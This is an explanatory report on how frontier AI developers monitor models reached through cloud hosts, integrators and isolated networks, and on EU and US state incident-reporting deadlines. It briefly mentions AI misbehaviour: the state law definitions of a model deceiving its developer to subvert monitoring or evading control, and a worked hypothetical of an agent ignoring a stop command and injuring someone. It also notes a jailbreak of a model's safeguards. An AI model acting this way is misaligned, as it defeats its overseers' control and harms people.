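# Monitoring frontier AI models that reach users through clouds, integrators and isolated networks

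## Who stands between a model developer and the people who use its model

Post-deployment monitoring of an AI model means finding out how the model behaves, and what people do with it, after its release. Testing before release reveals some of this, but people soon use a general-purpose model for tasks and in settings that its developer did not foresee. A frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, may be used in a chatbot, a bank's customer service, a programming tool and a ministry's document system all at once. The developer often runs none of those products, and it may have no contract with the people who use them and no copy of what they typed.

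A developer that does not hear about incidents or misuse cannot correct the model, close an account or warn anyone else. An incident is an event in which the model's behaviour or use caused harm or nearly did. Misuse is deliberate use of the model for a purpose that the law or the developer's terms forbid.

### Four parties and four routes

The developer trains the model and decides on its release. A cloud host runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. An integrator builds the model into a product or service for others, and the end user is the person or organisation that uses it. One company can fill several of these roles. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. In *Safe beyond sale* (2024), Stein and Dunlop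 also include people outside this chain who are affected by the use of a model but may never use it themselves, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter screens with AI.

The most direct route to users is the developer's own service, either a chat application or a programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer.

A cloud host can sell a model in the developer's place. Stein and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which hosts the French company Mistral's Mistral Large on its Azure cloud. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Anthropic's model Claude to enterprise customers through its Bedrock platform (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan to sell ads* (Rijo, 2026) also names Google and Microsoft as resellers.

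On the integrator's route, the end user deals with a product that has its own name and terms. Someone practising Spanish in Duolingo Max was using OpenAI's GPT-4, but was Duolingo's customer. The last route leads into an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the developer, as with some classified government networks. The customer's side runs the model there.

Companies can combine these routes. Suppose a hospital buys a note-taking tool from a software firm, and the firm reaches the model through a cloud host. Two companies then stand between the developer and the doctor who uses the tool, and the patient is one step further away. Some integrators also buy through a gateway, a company that offers many developers' models over a single connection. Downloadable weights, the numerical parameters with which anyone can run a copy of the model, are the extreme case. According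 to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer then has no central point from which to observe use and cannot retract the model.

### What a developer might want to know

Prompts and outputs are the most informative data and the most sensitive. Stein and colleagues note that users and application developers often expect privacy from the model's host, although the host may still process the data anonymously for safety monitoring and commercial reasons. A cloud host's terms determine how long it keeps this data and who may read it.

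Account and usage data are less detailed. Each request to a major commercial model produces a record of how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) were used for input, output and, for some models, intermediate reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists such records for Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Google. Bedrock customers get these records through AWS's intermediary layer, alongside AWS's own billing data. Whoever holds the records can spot a sudden jump in volume, or a customer working through the night, without learning what the requests were about.

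A flag is an automated signal that an interaction, or a pattern of interactions, may be misuse or a malfunction. It usually comes from a classifier, a system that scores traffic for signs of harm. OpenAI tells application developers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. To tell whether flagged activity is actually misuse or a malfunction, someone needs to see the content and often to know something about the customer's business.

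People report harm through complaints, support tickets, lawyers' letters and newspaper articles. These reports describe consequences, which request logs do not contain, but they tend to be incomplete at first. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that the number of users harmed may be hard to assess at the time of reporting, and suggest that such fields could be optional or left for a follow-up. "Incident reporting" also has a narrower official sense. In workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it means a formal notice to a public authority after a qualifying incident, as distinct from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, and from the work of containing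 an incident. All of these require that someone able to act on the problem has learned of it.

Outsiders also find flaws before anyone is harmed, such as a phrasing that defeats a model's safeguards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025), which scores developers' openness, looks for three channels for such findings: bug bounties, which pay for reported flaws; responsible disclosure policies; and safe harbours, which protect good-faith researchers from reprisal. These channels do not require access to customers' traffic, so a developer can keep them open however its model reaches users. They are less useful for products that outsiders cannot try, such as a tool inside a closed government network.

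### Why misuse and malfunction leave different traces

People who successfully misuse a model have no reason to report it, and the people they harm may not know that a model was involved. Any trace of the misuse is in the traffic, where classifiers look for signs such as a forbidden request, a run of refusals followed by rewordings, or one task split across several accounts.

When a model malfunctions, the company whose name is on the product is often better placed than the developer to find out. The request is innocent and the answer looks plausible, so a classifier trained to find forbidden requests flags nothing. The user relies on the answer, later finds it wrong, and complains to that company. Some malfunctions are visible in the output, as when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. But in an integrated product the fault may not lie in any single component.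 *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes risks that arise from interactions between technologies from several suppliers and stay hidden until the finished system is in use. A developer that reads only its own model's outputs could miss such a fault.

Public records give some idea of how much harm surfaces outside the traffic. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Malicious use accounted for 43% of them, and system failures and limitations for 13%. In 1,706 of the 3,828 cases of malicious use, nearly 45%, the records named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system, so a developer reading them might not learn whether its own model was involved. The proportions reflect what journalists find, because the databases rely on media coverage.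 The databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies and cover AI of all kinds. Malfunctions inside business software, which a customer and a supplier can settle between themselves, probably reach the press less often than scams do.

Earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that harm often falls on third parties, groups or society at large rather than on the system's users. For example, a fraudster might ask a model for a friendly letter about an investment. The developer sees only a request for a letter, if it sees anything. The victim discovers the loss weeks later in a bank statement and goes to the bank or the police, which have no reason to tell the developer.

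### Who sees what on each route

The starting position on each route is roughly as follows, before any contract changes it.

| Route | Who holds the content | Who knows the end user | Who can stop the use | Who hears of harm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, as far as the account details go | The developer | The developer, if the person harmed is a user |
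| Cloud host | The cloud host, and the customer in its own logs | The customer; the host knows the account | The host for the account, the customer for one user | The customer |
| Integrator's product, with the model bought from the developer | The integrator and the developer | The integrator; the developer has at most a pseudonym | The integrator for one user, the developer for a pseudonym or the whole account | The integrator |
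| Air-gapped or classified network | The operator of the network | The operator | The operator | The operator |

The last column applies to harm that a user notices. When the harm falls on someone else, the police, the press or a bank may hear of it before any company in the chain does.

OpenAI recommends that integrators attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a code that stands for one end user, made by hashing a username or email address so that the original is not visible. OpenAI can then connect a series of suspicious requests to one person without learning who that person is, and can block that identifier alone. The integrator, which knows whose code it is, has to prevent the blocked person from opening a new account. OpenAI does not require the identifiers, but under its rules for suspected cyber misuse, it may temporarily cut off an integrator's entire organisation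 if it cannot tell the users apart.

When a request passes through several intermediaries, the developer learns less about who sent it, though some identifying information can still get through. The gateway OpenRouter combines an integrator's user identifier into its own hashed identity and sends only that upstream. If the integrator supplies no identifier, all its end users look like a single account to the developer, and one person's violation can get them all blocked. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar service that sends identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among others. In both cases the developer can tell when the same person returns, but must ask the integrator for any further information.

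Stein and colleagues group post-deployment information by who is likely to have it, which helps explain the pattern in the table. The first class, model integration and usage, covers which applications use a model and how heavily. Hosts usually hold this information, for example as request volumes by industry or region. The second class, application usage, covers how people use the model in a particular product, including the intended task and whether the model can operate a web browser. Application developers usually hold this information. The third class, incidents and impacts, covers harmful events, near misses and wider effects on society. Observation in the world is usually the better source for these.

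The paper is a guide for governments to what they could request from companies, but a developer that sells through others is in a similar position. It lacks much of the information about how its model is integrated and used in applications unless hosts and integrators pass it on, and it must look for incidents in the same public sources as everyone else.

Stein and colleagues mainly recommend connecting the three classes, so that an incident can be traced to the use that caused it and then to a safeguard that needs repair. In practice, this requires a shared reference, such as the time of the request, the model version or a pseudonymous identifier, and a victim's report will seldom include one. They also see a drawback in reporting misuse statistics such as declined requests and closed accounts, because a company that must report the misuse it finds has a reason to find less.

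### The gaps that practitioners report

The broadest survey of these difficulties is the NIST report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

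Several of the gaps concern how information passes between companies. Participants asked what parties should report up and down the chain, and when. Rao and colleagues quote a finding from the 2024 edition of the transparency index that developers do not know how their model is used unless a deployer monitors use, or hears about it from its customer, and then shares what it has learned. The law can prevent that sharing, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent. Contracts can also prevent it, because companies have promised privacy to their enterprise customers. Where a system runs across many machines and services, the logs are also fragmented.

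Other gaps would remain even if the data were shared freely. Participants said that many organisations do not monitor for violations of their terms of service, that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that it was unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Even with access to the content, a developer may not know what a user intended. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio, its tool for analysing conversations in aggregate, cannot definitively establish this. On isolated networks, the NIST report records only a participant's unanswered question about how to monitor "in an air-gapped, secure environment".

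This is good evidence that practitioners lack agreed channels, but it is weak evidence of how many incidents go unheard as a result, because Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not count incidents. The organisers worked from notes and chat logs, without recordings, and the literature search stopped in June 2025. Cloud companies may also be under-represented. At the largest workshop, about 24 participants described themselves as compute providers or model hosts, compared with about 84 academic researchers, though people could choose more than one role.

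Participants did not settle who should monitor or who should fix problems after an incident. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for frameworks that specify how developers, platform providers and deployers hand incidents to one another, and for clear authority to take disruptive steps such as disabling an affected application.

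## What the law requires a developer to report, and when the clock starts

The European Union and three American states now require some AI companies to report serious events to a public authority. The laws differ on which events must be reported and on whose knowledge of an event starts the clock. Both differences matter when the event happens in a product that the developer neither runs nor observes.

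### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If a software firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of a developer's model, the developer is the provider of the model, the firm is the provider of the tool, and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

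The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the resulting text.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies directly to a developer if the act classes its model as one with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models). The developer must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The article sets no deadline in days and no event that starts the clock.

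A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to systems, meaning finished products, so an event in an integrator's product can count for the developer of the model inside it. Because one of these results must occur, successful misuse may qualify if the harm is serious enough, but an attempt that a classifier blocked would not.

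Article 55 does not require the integrator to tell the developer about any of this, though Article 53 does require the developer to give integrators documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations.

Article 73 is more exact, but it binds the provider of a high-risk system, which will often be the integrator. High-risk systems fall into categories listed in the act, including certain tools for law enforcement and border control. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred, as soon as the provider has established a causal link with the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it learns of the incident or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.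 The first report may be incomplete.

The mention of the deployer means that a customer's knowledge can start a supplier's deadline. "Where applicable" leaves it unclear when this happens.

Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data, from deployers or other sources, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Before the omnibus, the Commission was to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan, but it must now issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

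These duties do not yet fully apply. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, so a company relying on the later dates should check that those dates also cover reporting.

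The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both the model and the high-risk system generally reports to the AI Office, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and products under certain EU safety laws. In other cases, the national authority receives the report and must notify the Commission immediately. Article 73 does not require any authority to inform the model's developer, so the Commission may learn of an incident in an integrator's product before the developer does.

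A developer can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or it can show that it complies by other adequate means. The code's Safety and Security chapter deals with serious incidents in Commitment 9. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that compares AI companies' safety practices, summarises what signatories must do:

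- monitor outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases
- give downstream developers, users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents
- report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved
- send a final report within 60 days of resolution, and keep the records for at least five years.

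Each report must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. A developer could seldom supply these without the integrator's help. The institute's summary gives the length of the deadlines but not the event that starts them, so a signatory has to look that up in the code.

The code is the only one of the rules discussed here that expressly requires a reporting channel for integrators. Developers' practice seemed to lag behind this requirement. In a comparison whose latest entries date from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI did tell the institute that it had internal response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents.

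### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's archive of AI laws has an unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law, which the New York State Senate publishes as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

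All three require a frontier developer, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report. A cloud host or an integrator has no such duty unless it trains models on that scale. In New York and Illinois, only a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

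The laws require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or bodily injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to the model's weights. The second is death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which doesn't require an injury, is the model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

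"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

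Most incidents in an integrator's product would fall outside these definitions. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose and a patient dies, that could be a serious incident in the EU, but in the three states the developer would have nothing to report unless the error also amounted to a loss of control. Ordinary fraud committed with a model would not count either. China's rules are broader on this point. The Future of Life Institute describes a 2023 measure that requires providers of generative AI services to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities.

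If an event meets the definition, it doesn't matter who runs the product. The incident only has to pertain to one of the developer's frontier models, and the laws define deployment to include making a model available for combination with other software. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. To rely on that exclusion, a developer would need to know a good deal about the integrator's system.

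California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. Illinois allows 72 hours after the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. New York allows 72 hours after the developer either determines or reasonably believes that one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. All three also let the developer amend its first report.

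None of these laws expressly requires a developer to ask integrators about incidents or give them a dedicated channel. Two other provisions come closest. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a way for people to contact it, which an integrator's staff could use. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies critical safety incidents. In Illinois, the framework requirement begins in 2028.

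Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the New York governor's signing memo, under which a developer's report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The reporting section of the amended act does not include this provision, although a developer could presumably explain those limits anyway. The firm also notes that a presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, so the state deadlines may not last.

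### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | What starts the clock | Duty to seek or receive reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Not specified | Must keep track of serious incidents; no channel specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, often the integrator, usually to a national authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer | Must actively collect data on the system in use |
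| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it, to the relevant authorities | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Not in the institute's summary | Must monitor outside sources and give integrators, users and others a channel |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | The developer's discovery | None expressly; must publish a contact point |
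| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | None expressly; must publish a contact point |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Facts that support a reasonable belief | None expressly; must publish a contact point |

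### A twelve-day delay, worked through

Suppose an AI agent in an integrator's product ignores its operator's command to stop and seriously injures someone. The integrator learns of this on day 0 and tells the developer on day 12. Assume the event counts as a loss of control in the three states and as a serious incident in the EU.

If the clock starts when the developer learns of the injury, a 72-hour limit ends on day 15 and a 15-day limit on day 27. Under California's SB 53, the later date applies if the integrator's message counts as discovery, a term the law does not define. The state could then first hear of the injury almost four weeks after the integrator did, without anyone missing a deadline.

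Day 15 is the deadline in New York and Illinois only if the message contains enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred. A note that the agent kept running after a stop command and crushed someone's hand probably meets that test, but a note that a customer has had an accident probably does not. If the first message is vague and the logs with the necessary facts arrive on day 18, the deadline moves to day 21.

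The "reasonable belief" wording also prevents some delays. If a developer has the essential facts on day 12 but its engineers need until day 30 to confirm what happened, the report is still due on day 15 in Illinois. New York's act is less clear, because it joins its two starting points with "or" and does not state which prevails. On a lenient reading, a developer could count from its determination on day 30 and report on day 33. Counting from whichever event comes first is safer. The governor's memo had mentioned only a determination, so adding "reasonable belief" at least gives the state an argument against a developer that investigates slowly.

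None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge inside the company counts. If the integrator's message reaches a sales representative on day 12 and the safety team on day 19, an attorney general could argue that the developer learned the facts on day 12. Under that reading, the developer would have to alert an authority by day 13 if the 24-hour rule also applied, for example because other customers were still running the same agent.

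The European deadlines depend on each company's role. If the product is high-risk, the integrator's own deadline under Article 73 is day 15, three days after it told the developer. If the injured person had died immediately, the deadline would have been day 10, before the developer had heard about the incident. The integrator's customer may also have known first. If the customer knew five days before the integrator did, and its knowledge counts, the ordinary deadline also falls on day 10.

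The same could happen to the developer if it supplied the high-risk system itself and the other company only used it. The other company's knowledge on day 0 might then start the developer's clock, leaving it three days to report. The developer could meet that deadline with an incomplete first report.

Under Article 55, a developer that supplied only the model can hardly have delayed its report before day 12, when it first heard of the incident. The AI Office could still ask why the developer had no means of hearing sooner, since the article requires developers to keep track of serious incidents. If the code of practice's 15-day limit runs from when the developer became aware, it would end on day 27. No reporting deadline for the developer can shorten the twelve days before it hears, but a notice period in the integrator's contract could.

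### Whether these clocks reward not knowing

A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident seems to favour developers that learn of fewer incidents. If the integrator in the example had never written to the developer, the clock would not have started in California, New York or Illinois. A developer that opens a hotline or requires its integrators to report incidents faces more deadlines, and so more chances of being fined for missing one.

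The NIST workshop slides warn against designing information-sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations, presumably because companies will share less if each exchange might have legal consequences. This advice does not establish that any developer has avoided information for this reason.

How much a developer benefits from not knowing about an incident probably depends on the type of incident. An event that kills more than 50 people will be in the news, so the developer would soon learn of it, although it might not learn immediately that its model was involved. A model that deceives its developer may leave traces only in an integrator's logs, so a developer that does not ask the integrator might never find out.

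A duty to monitor can remove the reward for not looking, because failing to look then becomes a violation in itself. This argument is strongest for high-risk systems in the EU. Article 72 requires their providers to collect data actively, and under Article 73 a deployer's knowledge may start the reporting clock even if the provider has heard nothing. The argument is weaker for a developer that supplies only the model. The phrase "keep track of" in Article 55 creates only a vague duty to monitor, though the code of practice makes it concrete for the companies that sign.

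The three states' laws refer to "discovering" an incident or "learning facts" about it, and none makes a developer liable for what it should have known. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promises to review integrators' reports every week risks a fine if it stops. A company that promises less has less risk of a fine. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit of compliance with the state's framework requirements, including an assessment of the developer's internal controls. An auditor might notice that a developer has no way of hearing from integrators. But the law does not list such a channel among the things a framework must describe, so it is uncertain whether the auditor would treat its absence as a failure to comply.

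A developer that avoids learning about incidents still runs risks. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to all three states, so an integrator could report one without telling the developer. A developer that claims to monitor its released models while avoiding reports of incidents may also violate the ban on materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. An unfixed fault can also lead to further harm and lawsuits.

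These pressures may be enough for a careful company, but they do little to change a company that would rather not receive bad news from its integrators. Lawmakers could start the reporting clock when a developer should have discovered an incident or, as the code of practice does, require a reporting channel for integrators.

### Military, national-security and police use

The EU act does not apply to AI systems that a company sells, or a public or private organisation uses, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a document tool that a defence ministry also uses for civilian work would not obviously qualify. The exemption applies to systems, so a developer that also sells the same model to the public keeps its duties under Article 55. It would probably not have to report an incident inside an exempt system.

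The act covers police use, but the monitoring duty in Article 72 does not extend to law-enforcement deployers' "sensitive operational data", meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A company that sells a high-risk tool to the police therefore cannot use Article 72 to demand such data. Article 73 has no equivalent exception, so the company must still report a serious incident it learns about, perhaps without the records that would explain it.

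The American exemption is partial. All three states exclude lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, but only two kinds of critical safety incident depend on that definition. The exclusion does not cover injuries that result from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights. On the wording alone, a developer would have to report such an injury even if it happened on a classified federal network.

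Federal secrecy law would presumably prevent a developer from giving classified details to a state. The state laws allow national-security redactions in documents that developers publish, and they exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but their reporting sections contain no express exception for classified information. The exclusion also doesn't mention state police or foreign armed forces. A loss-of-control injury at a European defence ministry could therefore be reportable in California but fall outside the EU's own act.

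## Monitoring through a cloud provider that holds the traffic

A cloud host's contracts and technical settings determine whether the developer sees any prompts or outputs. Amazon Bedrock is a useful example because AWS changed its rules for Anthropic's most capable models twice in 2026.

### How Bedrock keeps the developer out

On Bedrock, AWS runs each model developer's models in a separate "model deployment account". According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, customers' requests stay within AWS's network and the developer cannot access the account. So Anthropic, for example, cannot read logs of the prompts customers send to its models on Bedrock.

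Anthropic's contract with customers matched this. As of 12 June 2026, its *Service Specific Terms* stated that the technology Anthropic supplies to Bedrock and Google's cloud gives Anthropic no access to customers' content there.

AWS also told customers that Bedrock did not store their prompts and outputs, and that only automated abuse detection examined them. But the AWS Service Terms of 1 June, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, allowed AWS to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations. Customers could rely on AWS not to pass their content to the developer, but they had less assurance that AWS kept no copy itself.

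### The changes of June to September 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted customers. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic classified both as Covered Models. Its *Covered Models* defines these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic requires their prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform. This overrides zero data retention, under which nobody keeps prompts and outputs once the model has processed a request.

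This ended the old separation for Bedrock customers. AWS announced that anyone who wanted Fable 5 had to agree to share data with Anthropic, which required human review as well as retention. The data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". In mid-June, AWS's *Data retention* listed `provider_data_share` as the only setting that either model accepted. AWS blocked requests from accounts set to zero retention. It also amended its Service Terms on 9 June so that, by opting in, a customer instructed AWS to transfer content and associated metadata to Anthropic.

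Earlier Claude models kept their old rules, which left a gap in monitoring. If Fable 5's classifier declined a request and the customer had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead, AWS did not share that answer with Anthropic, which could presumably see only the declined request.

The two companies also described the data's location differently. AWS told customers that the data left AWS, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says it stays there. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, suggested that both could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Farris wrote that neither company had given customers a direct answer in writing.

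On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers for a reason unrelated to data retention. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it did so to comply with an order to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to bypass its safeguards. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

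Bedrock's rules changed for the second time on 1 September. ConductAtlas compared that day's Service Terms with those of 20 August and found that AWS had deleted the clause on transferring content to Anthropic. On the same day, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that will let eligible customers store the monitoring data themselves.

AWS now performs the review. Under the late-November rules in AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must choose the `aws_review` setting. AWS then keeps their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and does not give them to Anthropic, though its own staff may review them. The June setting still works but no longer shares anything. Customers who had already consented to sharing did not have to agree again, because AWS treats that consent as also covering its own review.

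The old clause permitted transfers to Anthropic for the two months after the models returned, but it does not show how much content AWS transferred.

A customer who buys "Claude on AWS" may be using either Bedrock or the Claude Platform on AWS. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

### What AWS keeps, and for which models

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 and runs automated analysis on it after the model has answered. If a classifier flags something, AWS staff may look at it. AWS may then email the account holder to ask about the use, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply.

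For OpenAI's models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. Four of OpenAI's open-weight models are exempt from this. The OpenAI rule is better for most customers' privacy because AWS keeps no copy of ordinary requests, but it also means that AWS cannot go back to requests that looked harmless when they arrived.

### Where Anthropic's and AWS's rules do not match

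Anthropic's policy is to keep Covered Model data for "at least 30 days" on every platform, whereas AWS keeps it for "up to 30 days". Only exactly 30 days satisfies both. On Bedrock, AWS holds the data, so an investigator should assume the record is gone after day 30, and possibly earlier. Anthropic makes an exception for data under a safety investigation, and PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that the company keeps flagged content for up to two years. AWS's rules for Bedrock allow no such extension unless the law requires it. If a victim first complains in the sixth week, AWS has probably deleted the conversation that caused the harm.

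AWS's abuse-detection page of 4 November lists only Fable 5 and 5.1 because Anthropic did not designate Fable 5.2 a Covered Model until 9 November. AWS's retention page of 23 November includes 5.2 and applies the same rule to all three models. The retention page no longer lists any Mythos model, so the current rule for vetted Mythos customers on Bedrock is unclear.

The companies' documents also conflict on who may read the data. A July version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* gives Anthropic the right to retain and review Covered Model data, including data from cloud platforms, but AWS states that it does not share the content "today". Customers have probably given Anthropic a permission that it cannot currently use on Bedrock. Since AWS's statement covers only the present, a customer who needs a lasting guarantee would have to get one in its own contract.

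Anthropic says zero data retention is unavailable for Covered Models, but customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can have it temporarily. AWS has set 31 December 2026 as the end date on Bedrock. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to these customers.

### Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry

Google applies stricter monitoring to other companies' models that it classes as "Advanced AI". According to Google Cloud, the class includes every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts and responses to these models for up to 30 days, so it keeps ordinary OpenAI traffic that AWS would not. Some newer Opus and Sonnet models count as Advanced AI only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's programme for vetted cybersecurity work.

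Customers must first accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which lets Google store this data outside the customer's account and have authorised staff review it when necessary. A reseller must impose equivalent duties on its own customers and give Google the right to enforce them.

Google's rules are less clear about what developers see. Google says that both it and "Model Providers" run automated tools on the logged data, which implies that Anthropic and OpenAI have at least automated access. Google also says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic, but does not repeat this for later versions. Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. These statements are compatible if Anthropic's tools work inside Google's systems. The sharing requirement could also be left over from June, as AWS's old setting was.

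Anthropic handles the traffic much more directly on Microsoft Foundry. It runs the model and is the data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Customers can choose whether Azure's machines or Anthropic's process their requests. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Anthropic remains the operator either way. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic safeguards can send flagged content to its Trust and Safety staff, even from deployments on Azure.

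Foundry customers can get zero data retention for older Claude models. Those who have it and also want a Covered Model must set up a separate Azure subscription with retention switched on. Anthropic says that retained data stays with the host on Bedrock and Google, but does not say this for Foundry.

This arrangement follows from how Microsoft sells Claude, and other models on Foundry work differently. Where Microsoft hosts another company's model as a "serverless API", Microsoft is the data processor and does not share prompts with that company. Microsoft itself also runs OpenAI's models on Azure. Anyone setting up monitoring therefore needs to know which company operates the model, since this can differ between models on the same cloud.

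### What reaches the developer

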